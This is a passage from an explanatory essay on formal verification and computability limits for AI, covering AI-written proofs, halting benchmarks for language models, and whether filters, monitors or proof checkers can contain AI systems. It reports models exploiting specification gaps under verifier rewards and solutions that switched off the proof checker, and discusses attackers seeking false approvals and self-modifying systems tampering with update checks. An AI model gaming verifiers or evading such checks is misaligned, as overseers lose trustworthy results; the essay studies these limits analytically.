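Most rows do not measure progress over time, because they use different tasks and budgets. The Verina problems allow a rough comparison because they also appear in the 2025 benchmark, where the best single model solved 15.3% of them in Lean. Eleven months later, GPT-5.5 solved 72.0% with ordinary Lean tools and 77.2% when it followed P³, a procedure that plans the program and the proof together. Better models account for only part of the gain, because the newer system could spend up to three hours and $30 on each task.

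Larger programs are harder to prove correct. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 real software projects into Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best AI agent fully solved 27 of the projects, and ten were not solved by any agent. On the unsolved projects, agents tended to prove specifications one at a time instead of first proving general lemmas (intermediate results) that many proofs could share.

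With human guidance, an AI system has also proved part of a real compiler correct. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a proof about CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. One stage of the compiler names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let a be g(x), then return f(a)". Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a proof of about 7,800 lines that this stage preserves the meaning of terminating programs. The work took about 96 hours, and no person wrote any of the proof directly.

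Human experts needed several months for a similar stage. The AI used their proof as a template, so the two periods are not directly comparable. But one of those experts had earlier tried to write the new proof by hand and set it aside, partly because of its complexity. The AI also found a counterexample showing that the experts' method for programs that never terminate does not work for the new stage.

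### Weak and wrong specifications

Success rates like these mean little if the specifications are so weak that useless programs meet them. Tan trained language models by rewarding them whenever Dafny's verifier accepted their programs, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But inspection showed that the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the defective tasks and let the models revise their work, the share of programs verified on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

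To screen out such failures, Bursuc and colleagues rejected solutions that switched off the proof checker or replaced a requirement with one that is always true. They also inspected a sample of the accepted solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

Li and colleagues ran the original software to confirm that its results met each new specification. They then deliberately added errors to the software, and 98.6% of the altered versions failed the specifications. Ye and colleagues let AI agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was wrong. The proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

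A specification can also be accurate but incomplete. Breen and colleagues' system produced verified programs for 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty, but only 6 of these programs passed the competition's tests. The other 46 gave no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory, which the specifications did not limit.

### The gap between specification and intention

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen.

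In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) opens his case against trusting verification too much with this incident. He writes that designers first form a simplified model of the world, then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, but it does not compare the model with the world. If the designers of the warning system had left the moon out of their model, a proof of correctness would not have revealed the omission. Smith proposed that computer scientists call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

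This problem is unrelated to undecidability. Even a universal checker, if one could exist, would have compared the warning system only with its specification, so it could have approved the system and the false alarm would still have occurred.

The usual reply is that people can test and revise specifications, just as they do programs. In Smith's own example, a program must factor a number C, and the specification asks for numbers A and B with A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets this specification. Someone who tries the input 14 and gets 1 and 14 will notice the mistake and add that neither factor may be 1. The program might then return −1 and −14, so the specification needs another correction. Smith accepts that this process is useful and that trying to write a proof often reveals such mistakes.

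But a test catches only mistakes that somebody thought to look for, and a simulation contains the same model as the specification. Smith therefore gave more weight to experience in use, where a system has room to fail and people can correct it. The missile-defence system the United States was planning in 1985 could never have had a realistic trial. He also noted that proofs then covered programs of at most several hundred lines. seL4 and CompCert have since passed that limit, but his point about models applies to programs of any size.

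In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how useful a good specification is in practice. They wrote formal specifications for 500 real problem reports from open-source software. One report was about a plotting program that cut off part of a chart. The specification for that report requires that every point lie inside the chart's frame and that each side of the frame touch at least one point.

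Ma and colleagues found that about a quarter of the repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed all the hidden tests were still wrong on some other input. When they gave the model a correct formal specification, it solved 95.1% of the problems, up from 85.0%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed the researchers' review. The most common fault was leaving part of the required behaviour unspecified. The researchers checked their own specifications against the problem reports, the existing tests and deliberately faulty programs, but they acknowledge that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches what people meant in ordinary language.

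## How often checkers must be wrong

Most answers from AI systems come without a checkable proof. A language model asked whether a program will ever stop usually gives a "yes" or "no" with some reasoning, and the answer is useful only if such answers are usually right. Several recent papers argue from computability theory that no language model can entirely avoid *hallucinating*, or fluently stating falsehoods. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) makes this claim for every computable language model, whatever its architecture or training data.

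The version closest to the halting theorem is in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a model that answers every question of the form "does program p halt on input x?" with yes or no gets infinitely many of them wrong.

### The lookup-table proof

Suppose that a model M is wrong about only finitely many questions. Put those questions in a table, together with the right answers, and write this program:

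```
PATCHED(p, x):
    if the question (p, x) is in the table:
        return the answer from the table
    else:
        return M's answer to (p, x)
```

PATCHED always finishes and is always right, so it decides halting. No program can do that, so M must be wrong about infinitely many questions.

This step is valid even though nobody could actually write PATCHED, since nobody knows which questions M gets wrong and some of the right answers may be beyond anyone's ability to prove. The halting theorem rules out every decider, including any that nobody can find, and a correct table exists for every finite list of questions. Valmari (2013) makes the same point about a similar table in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*.

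Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the proof to models that give each answer a probability. If the right answer had a probability above one half for all but finitely many programs, a decider could pick the more probable answer and use a table for the exceptions. They also claim that a model can escape the limit by retrieving outside information, which they represent as an oracle that always supplies the right answer. But a real retrieval system uses a program to search a finite collection of documents. The model and the retrieval system together are still computable, so the theorem applies to them.

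Mohsin and colleagues also claim that for any computable list of models, there is a computable function that every model on the list gets wrong infinitely often. Their proof chooses the right answer for input k to contradict model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. Contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on fixes the proof, because each model then appears infinitely often. However, the function is defined only to contradict the models, so its values need not answer any question that a person would ask.

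### Infinitely many errors at a rate of zero

A checker that is wrong about every second question makes infinitely many errors, and so does one that is wrong only about questions whose numbers are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). The first has an error rate of 50%. The second has an error rate that tends to zero. It is 0.1% over the first million questions (1,000 errors) and 0.0001% over the first trillion (a million errors).

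Halting questions can behave like the second case. Valmari describes a variant of C++ in which a program runs normally only if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Halting is still undecidable, because anyone can add enough spaces to the start of an ordinary program. In a similar language, programs are strings of bits and run normally only if the first half is all zeros. A checker that always answers "halts" is wrong about at most one in a million 40-bit programs and one in 10^15 100-bit programs. It still makes infinitely many errors, because infinitely many of the padded programs run forever.

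*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) separates the two notions in another setting, where an algorithm has to keep producing valid strings of a language. It proves that for some collections of languages, an algorithm can bring its error rate down to zero, even though no algorithm can keep its total number of errors finite.

The error rate also depends on which questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) responds to the inevitability theorems. It shows that with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data, the total probability of error can be made arbitrarily small, even if errors occur on infinitely many inputs. This is possible because probabilities add up to 1. If each question has a fixed probability of being asked, then the questions above some length have a combined probability below one in a million. A model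 that answered every shorter question correctly would be wrong less than once in a million questions on average, whatever it did with the rest. There may be far too many shorter questions for this to be practical, but that is a limit of resources. The paper concludes that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not computability.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that this result assumes the training data represent the situations the model will face. In an open world, no finite experience guarantees correct future answers. This matters to anyone who deploys a model, but the problem comes from learning from examples and would remain even if halting were decidable.

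Some theorems do put a lower limit on the error rate, but they come from statistics. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about *calibrated* models, whose confidence matches how often they are right. Such a model must hallucinate at least as often as the fraction of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. Unlike the lookup-table proof, this result gives a number that researchers can estimate, and that number depends on the training data.

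### What changes if a checker may answer "unknown"

The lookup-table proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no. Valmari also studies testers that may answer "I don't know" but must otherwise be right. One of them runs the program for up to 9^(9^n) steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. It answers "yes" if the program halts in that time, "no" if the program returns to an earlier configuration, and "I don't know" otherwise. This tester would be extremely slow but never wrong. For testers that may abstain, the lookup-table proof shows only that wrong answers and abstentions together are infinite in number, and all of them could be abstentions.

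Shi and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure, but for users a refusal can be very different from a wrong answer. If a checker answers "unknown" about a braking controller, engineers can test the controller further or redesign it, but if the checker wrongly approves it, they may install it in a car.

Of course, a system that abstains on every question never hallucinates either. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore studies the trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions. Abstaining only on programs that never halt is not enough to escape the limit. Consider the programs that print 0 and stop when run on their own text, and those that print 1 and stop. Suppose that a system always finishes, correctly reports what each of these programs prints, and may say anything at all about other programs. Then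 we could write:

```
CONTRADICT(p):
    ask the system what p prints when run on its own text
    if the answer is "0":
        print 1
    else:
        print 0
```

CONTRADICT always finishes and prints 0 or 1 when run on its own text, so the system has to be right about it. But if the system answers "0", CONTRADICT prints 1, and if the system gives any other answer, including "unknown", CONTRADICT prints 0. So no such system exists. Any system that always finishes must sometimes abstain or be wrong, even about programs that halt.

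### Most random Turing machines fall off the tape

None of this shows how common the hard programs are. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that they are rare for one type of Turing machine. The tape of these machines has a left edge and continues forever to the right. If the head tries to move left from the first square, it falls off and the computation ends, which does not count as halting. A fast program can correctly decide halting for a share of all possible n-state rule tables that approaches 100% as n grows.

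The program runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or enters some state for the second time. This takes at most n steps. In the first two cases the program finds the answer, and in the third it stops without one.

The method works because a randomly chosen machine with very many states keeps entering new ones at first. Half of all rules for a new state move the head left and half move it right, so the head moves as if by coin toss. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a random walk eventually reaches the edge with probability 1. If the machine has enough states, the chance that the head falls off is 50% at the first step, about 75% within ten steps, and about 92% within 100 steps.

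So the typical machine moves about for a short time and falls off the end of its tape. The proof doesn't work for machines whose tape is endless in both directions, such as Busy Beaver machines. Hamkins and Miasnikov can settle only about 13.5% of these, the ones whose rules never mention the halting state. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015), Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen described it as still an open question whether a checker's success rate can approach 100% on these machines.

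Hamkins and Miasnikov themselves warn that results about "almost all programs" depend on details that usually don't matter. If C++ texts with syntax errors counted as programs, almost no program would run. People write programs for a purpose, and the loops in them do not behave like random walks. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that checkers will do well on real software.

### Languages in which failures stay common

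Bienvenu and colleagues avoid such accidents by considering only *optimal* programming languages. Roughly, a language is optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language. The language that requires half of each program to be zeros is not optimal, because it doubles the length of every useful program.

In an optimal language, no checker's failure rate tends to zero, if we count both wrong and missing answers as failures. The reason involves the number of halting programs of up to n bits, which the program SETTLE also needed. That number contains about n bits of information. If a checker failed on only one program in 1,024, we could count its "yes" answers and get the number to within that margin, which would give us about ten of its bits. If the failure rate tended to zero, we would get more and more bits, but a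 checker of fixed length can provide only a limited number. Bienvenu and colleagues show that this also holds for checkers that toss coins.

However, the guaranteed failure rate can be tiny. Valmari proved a similar theorem for C++ programs that read their input from a file. He excluded comments because otherwise most long programs would just be shorter ones with comments added. In his proof, he builds a new program from the tester. If the new program is s bytes long, the tester fails on more than one in 256^(s+1) of all program–input pairs of any large enough size. For s = 1,000, that is about one in 10^2411. For a tester as large as a language model with a trillion bytes of parameters, the denominator would have more than two trillion digits. The true failure rate may be far higher, but this theorem gives no reason to expect failures that anyone would notice.

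### When someone chooses the input to cause an error

A low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker. If a checker is wrong about one program in a million, a user who submits 1,000 random programs has about a 0.1% chance of getting a wrong answer. But an attacker who knows of a program it misjudges can submit that program every time.

An attacker who has the checker's text can also build a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts, as in the halting proof. This is impractical against a large language model, because the program would have to contain the model and would be far longer than any text the model can read. An attacker would do better to vary ordinary programs until the model makes a mistake, or to hide an unsolved mathematical problem in a loop condition.

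If the operators list the bad program as an exception, the attacker can look for another. A sound checker offers better protection, because the attacker can make it abstain but not approve an incorrect program, and the operators can refuse to run anything it has not approved. Language models are not sound checkers, so an attacker may be able to get a false approval from them. Filters on the output of AI systems have the same problem.

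### Language models on 2,328 C programs

Since the theorems don't predict how often language models fail on programs that people write, researchers have to measure it. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested five models on 2,328 programs in the language C from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). About two-thirds of the programs terminate on every input, and the rest run for ever on at least one. Here is a simplified version of one that does not always terminate:

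```
LOOP(x, y):
    while y > 0:
        if x < 0:
            y = −x − 1
        else:
            y = y − 1
```

If x is −5 and y is 1, the loop sets y to 4 on every pass and never ends. The program runs forever exactly when x is below −1 and y is above 0.

A model that answers "does not terminate" must also supply a *witness*, a diagram of a path through the program that enters a loop and can go round it for ever. A verification tool called UAutomizer then checks the witness. The competition scores each answer as follows:

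| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "terminates" gains points on average only if the answer is right more than 94% of the time. The same threshold applies to "does not terminate", even if every witness is valid. The final score weights four categories of programs equally and has a maximum of 4,079.

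Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model for every program. They first scored single answers picked at random. They then drew ten answers at a time and accepted a verdict only if every "yes" or "no" among the ten agreed. Otherwise, they recorded "unknown".

| System | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers | "Unknown" with ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
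| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

The best conventional verification tool, PROTON, scored 3,685 in the competition, and UAutomizer came second with 3,334. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have come second and third. The comparison is inexact because the models did not enter the competition and ran on different hardware. The competition also accepts a witness if any of several tools validates it, whereas Sultan and colleagues used only one, which may have lowered the models' scores.

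The improvement from extra answers comes mainly from abstaining. If a model is right about a program 90% of the time and its answers are independent, ten answers will all be right with probability 35% and all be wrong with probability one in ten billion. Most of the time they will disagree, and the result will be "unknown", which carries no penalty. On a standard accuracy measure that counts "unknown" as a mistake, Qwen3-32B's score for non-terminating programs fell from 0.78 to 0.59. Agreement also cannot correct an error that the model makes every time.

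The models were much better at giving the right answer than at proving it. UAutomizer accepted the witnesses for about 41% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" answers and 25% of Qwen3-32B's. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but did not describe a valid endless path. The models did better when they could instead state a condition on the inputs, as in the description of LOOP above. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition on the first attempt 87% of the time and a valid diagram 80% of the time. On 40 programs with more complicated arithmetic, it gave the exact condition 77% of the time.

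All five models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly classified as terminating averaged about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those it wrongly classified as terminating averaged about 13,500. Longer programs also tend to be more complicated, so length may not be the cause. GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops and recursion but failed on 15% of one large group of programs that run several threads at once.

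The study shows that extra running time can greatly reduce the number of wrong answers on an undecidable class of questions, though it also leads to more abstentions. It was not a controlled test of scale, because the models differ in training as well as size. Sultan and colleagues also note that language models have done worse than specialised solvers on some decidable problems, such as whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Decidability is therefore a poor guide to how well a language model will do on a class of problems.

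The programs in the competition are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because models also did well with the new witness format. Most of the programs are small and self-contained, and nobody designed them to deceive a language model. Error rates could be higher on large software projects or on programs designed to deceive the model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Sultan and colleagues finished their work too late for the 2026 competition and suggest that language models could enter in 2027.

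## Whether an AI system can itself be certified

On the second reading of premise 4, the AI is the program that someone has to check. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no program can do this for a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than the most gifted people. They describe such a machine as a program R that acts on the world after receiving an input D, the state of the world. To contain it, operators would need a decider for the question "would running R on D harm humans?", so that they could block the harmful cases and allow the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues show that no such decider exists by considering this program:

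```
HALT_HARM(a, i):
    run a on i
    harm humans
```

The proof assumes that running program a on input i harms nobody by itself, because the computation is isolated from the world. HALT_HARM therefore does harm if and only if a halts on i, so a decider for harm would also decide halting. The proof is valid and uses the same construction as the proof of Rice's theorem.

### From every program to one system

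The theorem concerns all programs, but the operators of an AI want to know about their own. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the halting theorem does not make every program unpredictable. To apply their result to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine and that its language must include an operation that harms humans.

Fixing the program does not remove the difficulty completely, because the input still varies. If R carries out whatever instructions D contains, harmful ones included, then no program can decide for every D whether R does harm. But the ability to simulate any Turing machine is not enough for this, as a harmless example shows:

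```
LAMP(a, i):
    run a on i in isolation
    switch on a green lamp
```

LAMP can simulate every Turing machine, and no program can decide for every a and i whether the lamp comes on. Yet LAMP never launches a missile, because the lamp is the only thing it can operate. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) infer from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. But a system can be unpredictable in one respect and entirely predictable in another, as LAMP is, so for any given system one has to ask whether harm is like the lamp coming on or like the missile launch.

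seL4 is written in C, a general-purpose language, and its proof covers every input. This counters Alfonseca and colleagues' reason for dismissing formal verification, which is that it works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would use a general-purpose language and take in the state of the world. The practical obstacles are that an AI system is much larger than seL4 and that nobody has a precise specification of "harms humans". A checker that may answer "unknown" can avoid errors entirely, so Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that a small positive error rate will remain at best applies only to a checker that must answer "yes" or "no" about every program.

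### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that we may be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on what a program computes and not on how. Fox gives the example of a ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. If intelligence requires reasonable speed, two programs that compute the same function can differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox proves this for any limit on running time that a program can calculate from the length of the input.

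A trait outside Rice's theorem can still be undecidable. One example is "finishes on every input, and has an even number of characters in its text". This trait is not semantic, because it depends partly on the program's text. But a decider for it could also be used to decide which programs finish on every input, since anyone can add a space to a program of odd length without changing what it does. Fox therefore concludes only that the question about intelligence remains open until someone defines "intelligence" precisely. The objection does not affect the harm theorem, because HALT_HARM does not rely on Rice's theorem.

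The problem becomes decidable when the harm has a time limit. A checker can determine whether a program performs a forbidden action within its first n steps, because the program can read at most n symbols of input in that time and the checker can try every input it could read. A system with a fixed service life has such a limit, although trying every input would usually take far too long.

### Systems built to halt

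Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can check every possible AI. They propose that engineers build AIs only from components with a proven property, combined in ways proven to preserve it. This method yields infinitely many systems that all have the property, so engineers don't need to inspect each one afterwards.

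Halting is preserved when neural network layers are stacked. Each layer of a typical network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so each layer finishes, and so does the stack. Safety is harder to preserve. Two heaters that draw 10 amps each are safe separately on a 15-amp circuit, but not together. Someone therefore has to prove, for each property, which combinations preserve it.

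Loops can also remove the guarantee of halting. A language model writes one token at a time until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so operators cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An *agent*, a program that calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task, adds an outer loop that needs its own limit. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state. They want a practical limit, more like 2^80 steps than 2^1,000,000, and about 32 final states for specialists to examine. Grok 4's training run took about 400 times 2^80 operations.

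The preprint also claims that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. The version of SORT_UNTIL with bounded loops shows that this is not true in general, but it is true when the inputs also have a fixed size. A network that takes L bits has 2^L possible inputs, and a checker can test them all. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it possible in principle to check whether a system is safe, but does not make the system safe.

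Because 2^L is usually enormous, Melo and colleagues prefer a *judge*, a program that checks each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default instead. This takes one check per output and guarantees that the judge has approved everything the system returns. The main difficulty, they say, is writing a judge that approves the right things.

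### Filters and monitors

A judge of this kind is a filter. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Amer and colleagues show that if the model can produce any string, a perfect filter exists exactly when the set of forbidden strings is decidable.

One half of the proof is immediate, since a decider for the forbidden strings can serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose that a perfect filter exists, and use it to decide whether a string w is forbidden:

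```
FORBIDDEN(w):
    search for a prompt and random choices that make the model output w
    if the filter blocks w on that prompt:
        return "yes"
    else:
        return "no"
```

The search always ends, because the model can produce every string. A perfect filter therefore gives a decider.

A filter can perfectly enforce a ban on a list of phrases, because checking a text for them is decidable. Identifying false statements of arithmetic, or programs that would at some point perform a harmful action, is undecidable, so every filter meant to block them makes infinitely many mistakes. If it lets nothing forbidden through, it must block infinitely many permitted strings.

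As with hallucination, a filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Some finite set of strings accounts for all but a millionth of the model's outputs, so a filter could pass the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block at most one output in a million. We may not know how to write this filter, but because it exists, the theorem does not imply a minimum average error. Real models also have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many strings, and a perfect filter exists for each maximum length. For an undecidable policy, however, no program can construct the right filter for every maximum length.

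Amer and colleagues also study a *monitor*, which watches a program's actions as it runs and can stop it before any action. If harm means performing an action on a fixed list, and the monitor can observe every action, then it can let the program run and stop it just before the first listed action. This prevents all such harm without interfering with anything else.

Such a monitor contains HALT_HARM for every a and i. It stops the program when execution reaches the second line, without having to predict whether that will happen. The harm theorem therefore rules out sorting programs into harmful and harmless in advance, but it does not rule out containing them. Alfonseca and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion that containment is also impossible because they require the decision to be made before the program runs.

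The monitor works only if its list of harmful actions is complete and it can intercept all of them. If the harm is in text that the system delivers, such as false instructions, the monitor must first determine whether the text is harmful, and the theorem about filters applies again.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita replied to Melo and colleagues, arguing that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no program can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in some finite structure.

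Sentences of first-order logic describe objects and their relations with words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not". Some are true only in infinite structures. For example, "every number has a larger one", together with the usual rules for "larger", is true of the whole numbers but not of any finite collection of them.

The proof turns a program a and an input i into a sentence about a table with a row for each time step and a column for each square of the tape. The sentence states that the top row contains the input i, that each row follows from the one above by the rules of a, and that in some row the machine has halted. A finite table of this kind exists if and only if a halts on i, so a decider for such sentences would decide halting.

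A search through all finite structures will eventually find one that makes a given logical sentence true, if one exists, but no procedure can confirm every case in which none exists. Gumbau interprets the structures as hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

But a deployed system runs on particular hardware with a known amount of memory. Gumbau accepts that checking one fixed finite structure is decidable, though it may take an enormous amount of computation, but argues that an AI may change itself into a different structure. On fixed hardware, a program that rewrites itself only changes bits in memory. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m configurations, which include every later version of the program, so a checker that explores them all will reach every version. The system can leave this set only if it gains new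 memory, and the operators can require a new certificate before they connect any.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out proofs that cover a particular system at every size. For instance, the proof that merge sort is correct covers lists of all lengths.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau also models self-modification as a computable rule that takes a program's text and returns its successor's text. For certain rules, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor have the same safety status, either both safe or both unsafe. From this he infers that no algorithm can decide, given that a program is safe, whether its successor will be safe.

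This does not follow, as the preprint's example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it finishes on every input, and the rule produces a successor that runs for ever on every input except 0, so no successor is safe. Anyone who knows that the current program is safe therefore also knows that the next one will not be. The undecidable part is whether the current program is safe.

A different rule does make the future undecidable:

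```
SUCCESSOR(p):
    write a new program that does the following:
        run p on 0 to obtain a pair (a, i)
        run a on i
        perform a harmful action
```

A program that only prints a pair (a, i) is harmless, but a rule of self-modification can turn it into a successor that does harm if and only if program a halts on input i. No algorithm can predict for every such pair whether the successor will do harm. This proves that harm is undecidable under some rules of self-modification, but it does not prove the same for every rule.

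Gumbau makes the stronger claim that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A counterexample is an endless series of programs whose kth version prints the first k primes and stops. Each version computes something new, but one short proof shows that every version meets the specification "print only primes, then stop".

Operators can also refuse any change that comes without a proof:

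```
UPDATE(new program, proof):
    if the proof checker accepts this as a proof that the new program is safe:
        install the new program
    else:
        keep the old one
```

If the initial program is safe and the checker accepts only valid proofs, every version that UPDATE installs is safe. The installed programs must be unable to tamper with UPDATE, or each proof must show that the new program does not do so. Gumbau discusses this arrangement and agrees that the checking stays fast. He objects that the system will be unable to make some safe changes because it cannot find a short enough proof. He adds that repeated certification is not guaranteed to succeed. But if certification fails, the old program, which has already passed, continues to run.

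### Who checks the checker

A second AI could instead supervise the first. Gumbau argues that the supervisor must be able to represent everything the first AI can do, so it must also be a general AI. It then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end.

A proof checker avoids this regress because it only has to check a finished proof, not represent everything the AI can do. Gumbau's theorem about supervisors assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, which a proof checker does not need to do. The chain of supervisors can therefore end at a program small enough for people to read. They still have to trust its axioms, the hardware it runs on and the specification, but these do not grow as the AI becomes more intelligent.

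Gumbau also proves that a changing system can violate its specification at every stage and still pass every check, if the verifier examines the program's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. The theorem is correct about testing, and SORT_UNTIL illustrates the problem, but it does not apply to a verifier that checks a proof about the program's text.

### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

A further problem arises if an AI has to approve a successor that makes its own decisions by proof. Suppose that an agent performs an action only when it has proved, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster agent that follows the same rule and also uses S. To approve this successor in advance, it would like to prove the following for every action b:

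if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

The agent already relies on S, so this looks like a formality. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system of this kind can establish such a statement only when it is of no use. In the notation of *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), with S for the formal system:

if S ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then S ⊢ X.

Here "S ⊢" means "S proves", and Prov(X) is the statement that S proves X. So the agent can prove that it may trust its successor about action b only if it can already prove that b is safe, which would require it to do all the successor's reasoning itself.

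Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in four steps:

1. Suppose that S proves "if S proves X, then X", but does not prove X.
2. Add "not X" to the axioms of S. The larger system is consistent, because "not X" could contradict S only if S proved X.
3. From "not X" and the statement in step 1, the larger system proves that S does not prove X.
4. The larger system has then in effect proved its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

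Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for agents in 2013, and researchers now call it the *Löbian obstacle*. A related problem affects standard logics of knowledge, which have "if the agent knows X, then X is true" as an axiom for every X. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that several logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this.

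The successor could use a weaker system that the first agent can prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive strength.

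The same paper mentions limiting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. UPDATE can work this way. The agent then needs to prove only that its successor will submit every action to the same checker, which is a fact about the successor's text. The people who chose S have to judge whether S itself is trustworthy. They can reason in a stronger system, just as mathematicians use set theory to prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But the AI cannot adopt stronger rules of proof without their help.

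Other researchers do not require proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents keep their properties over time if they maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) doubts that proof offers much more certainty than probabilistic reasoning, because an agent's proofs about its environment rest on assumed probabilities. Language models do not choose their actions by proof, so the Löbian obstacle does not explain why they are hard to certify.

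### What people can prove about trained networks

The usefulness of UPDATE depends on whether anyone can produce proofs about real AI systems. A trained network with numbers of fixed precision and inputs of fixed size is finite, so every question about its outputs is decidable. But trying every input is infeasible even for small networks, since a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel has 2^6272, or about 10^1888, possible values.

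Verification tools use the structure of the network instead. Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Here is a very small one:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose we want to prove that y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never exceeds 1 when x is between −10 and 10. A quick method is to find the range of each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 10, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 9, so y lies between −9 and 10. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, so a sound checker using this method would return "unknown".

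The checker can then split the problem according to which ReLUs receive a negative number:

- If x is below 0, both ReLUs return 0, and y = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is active, and y = x.
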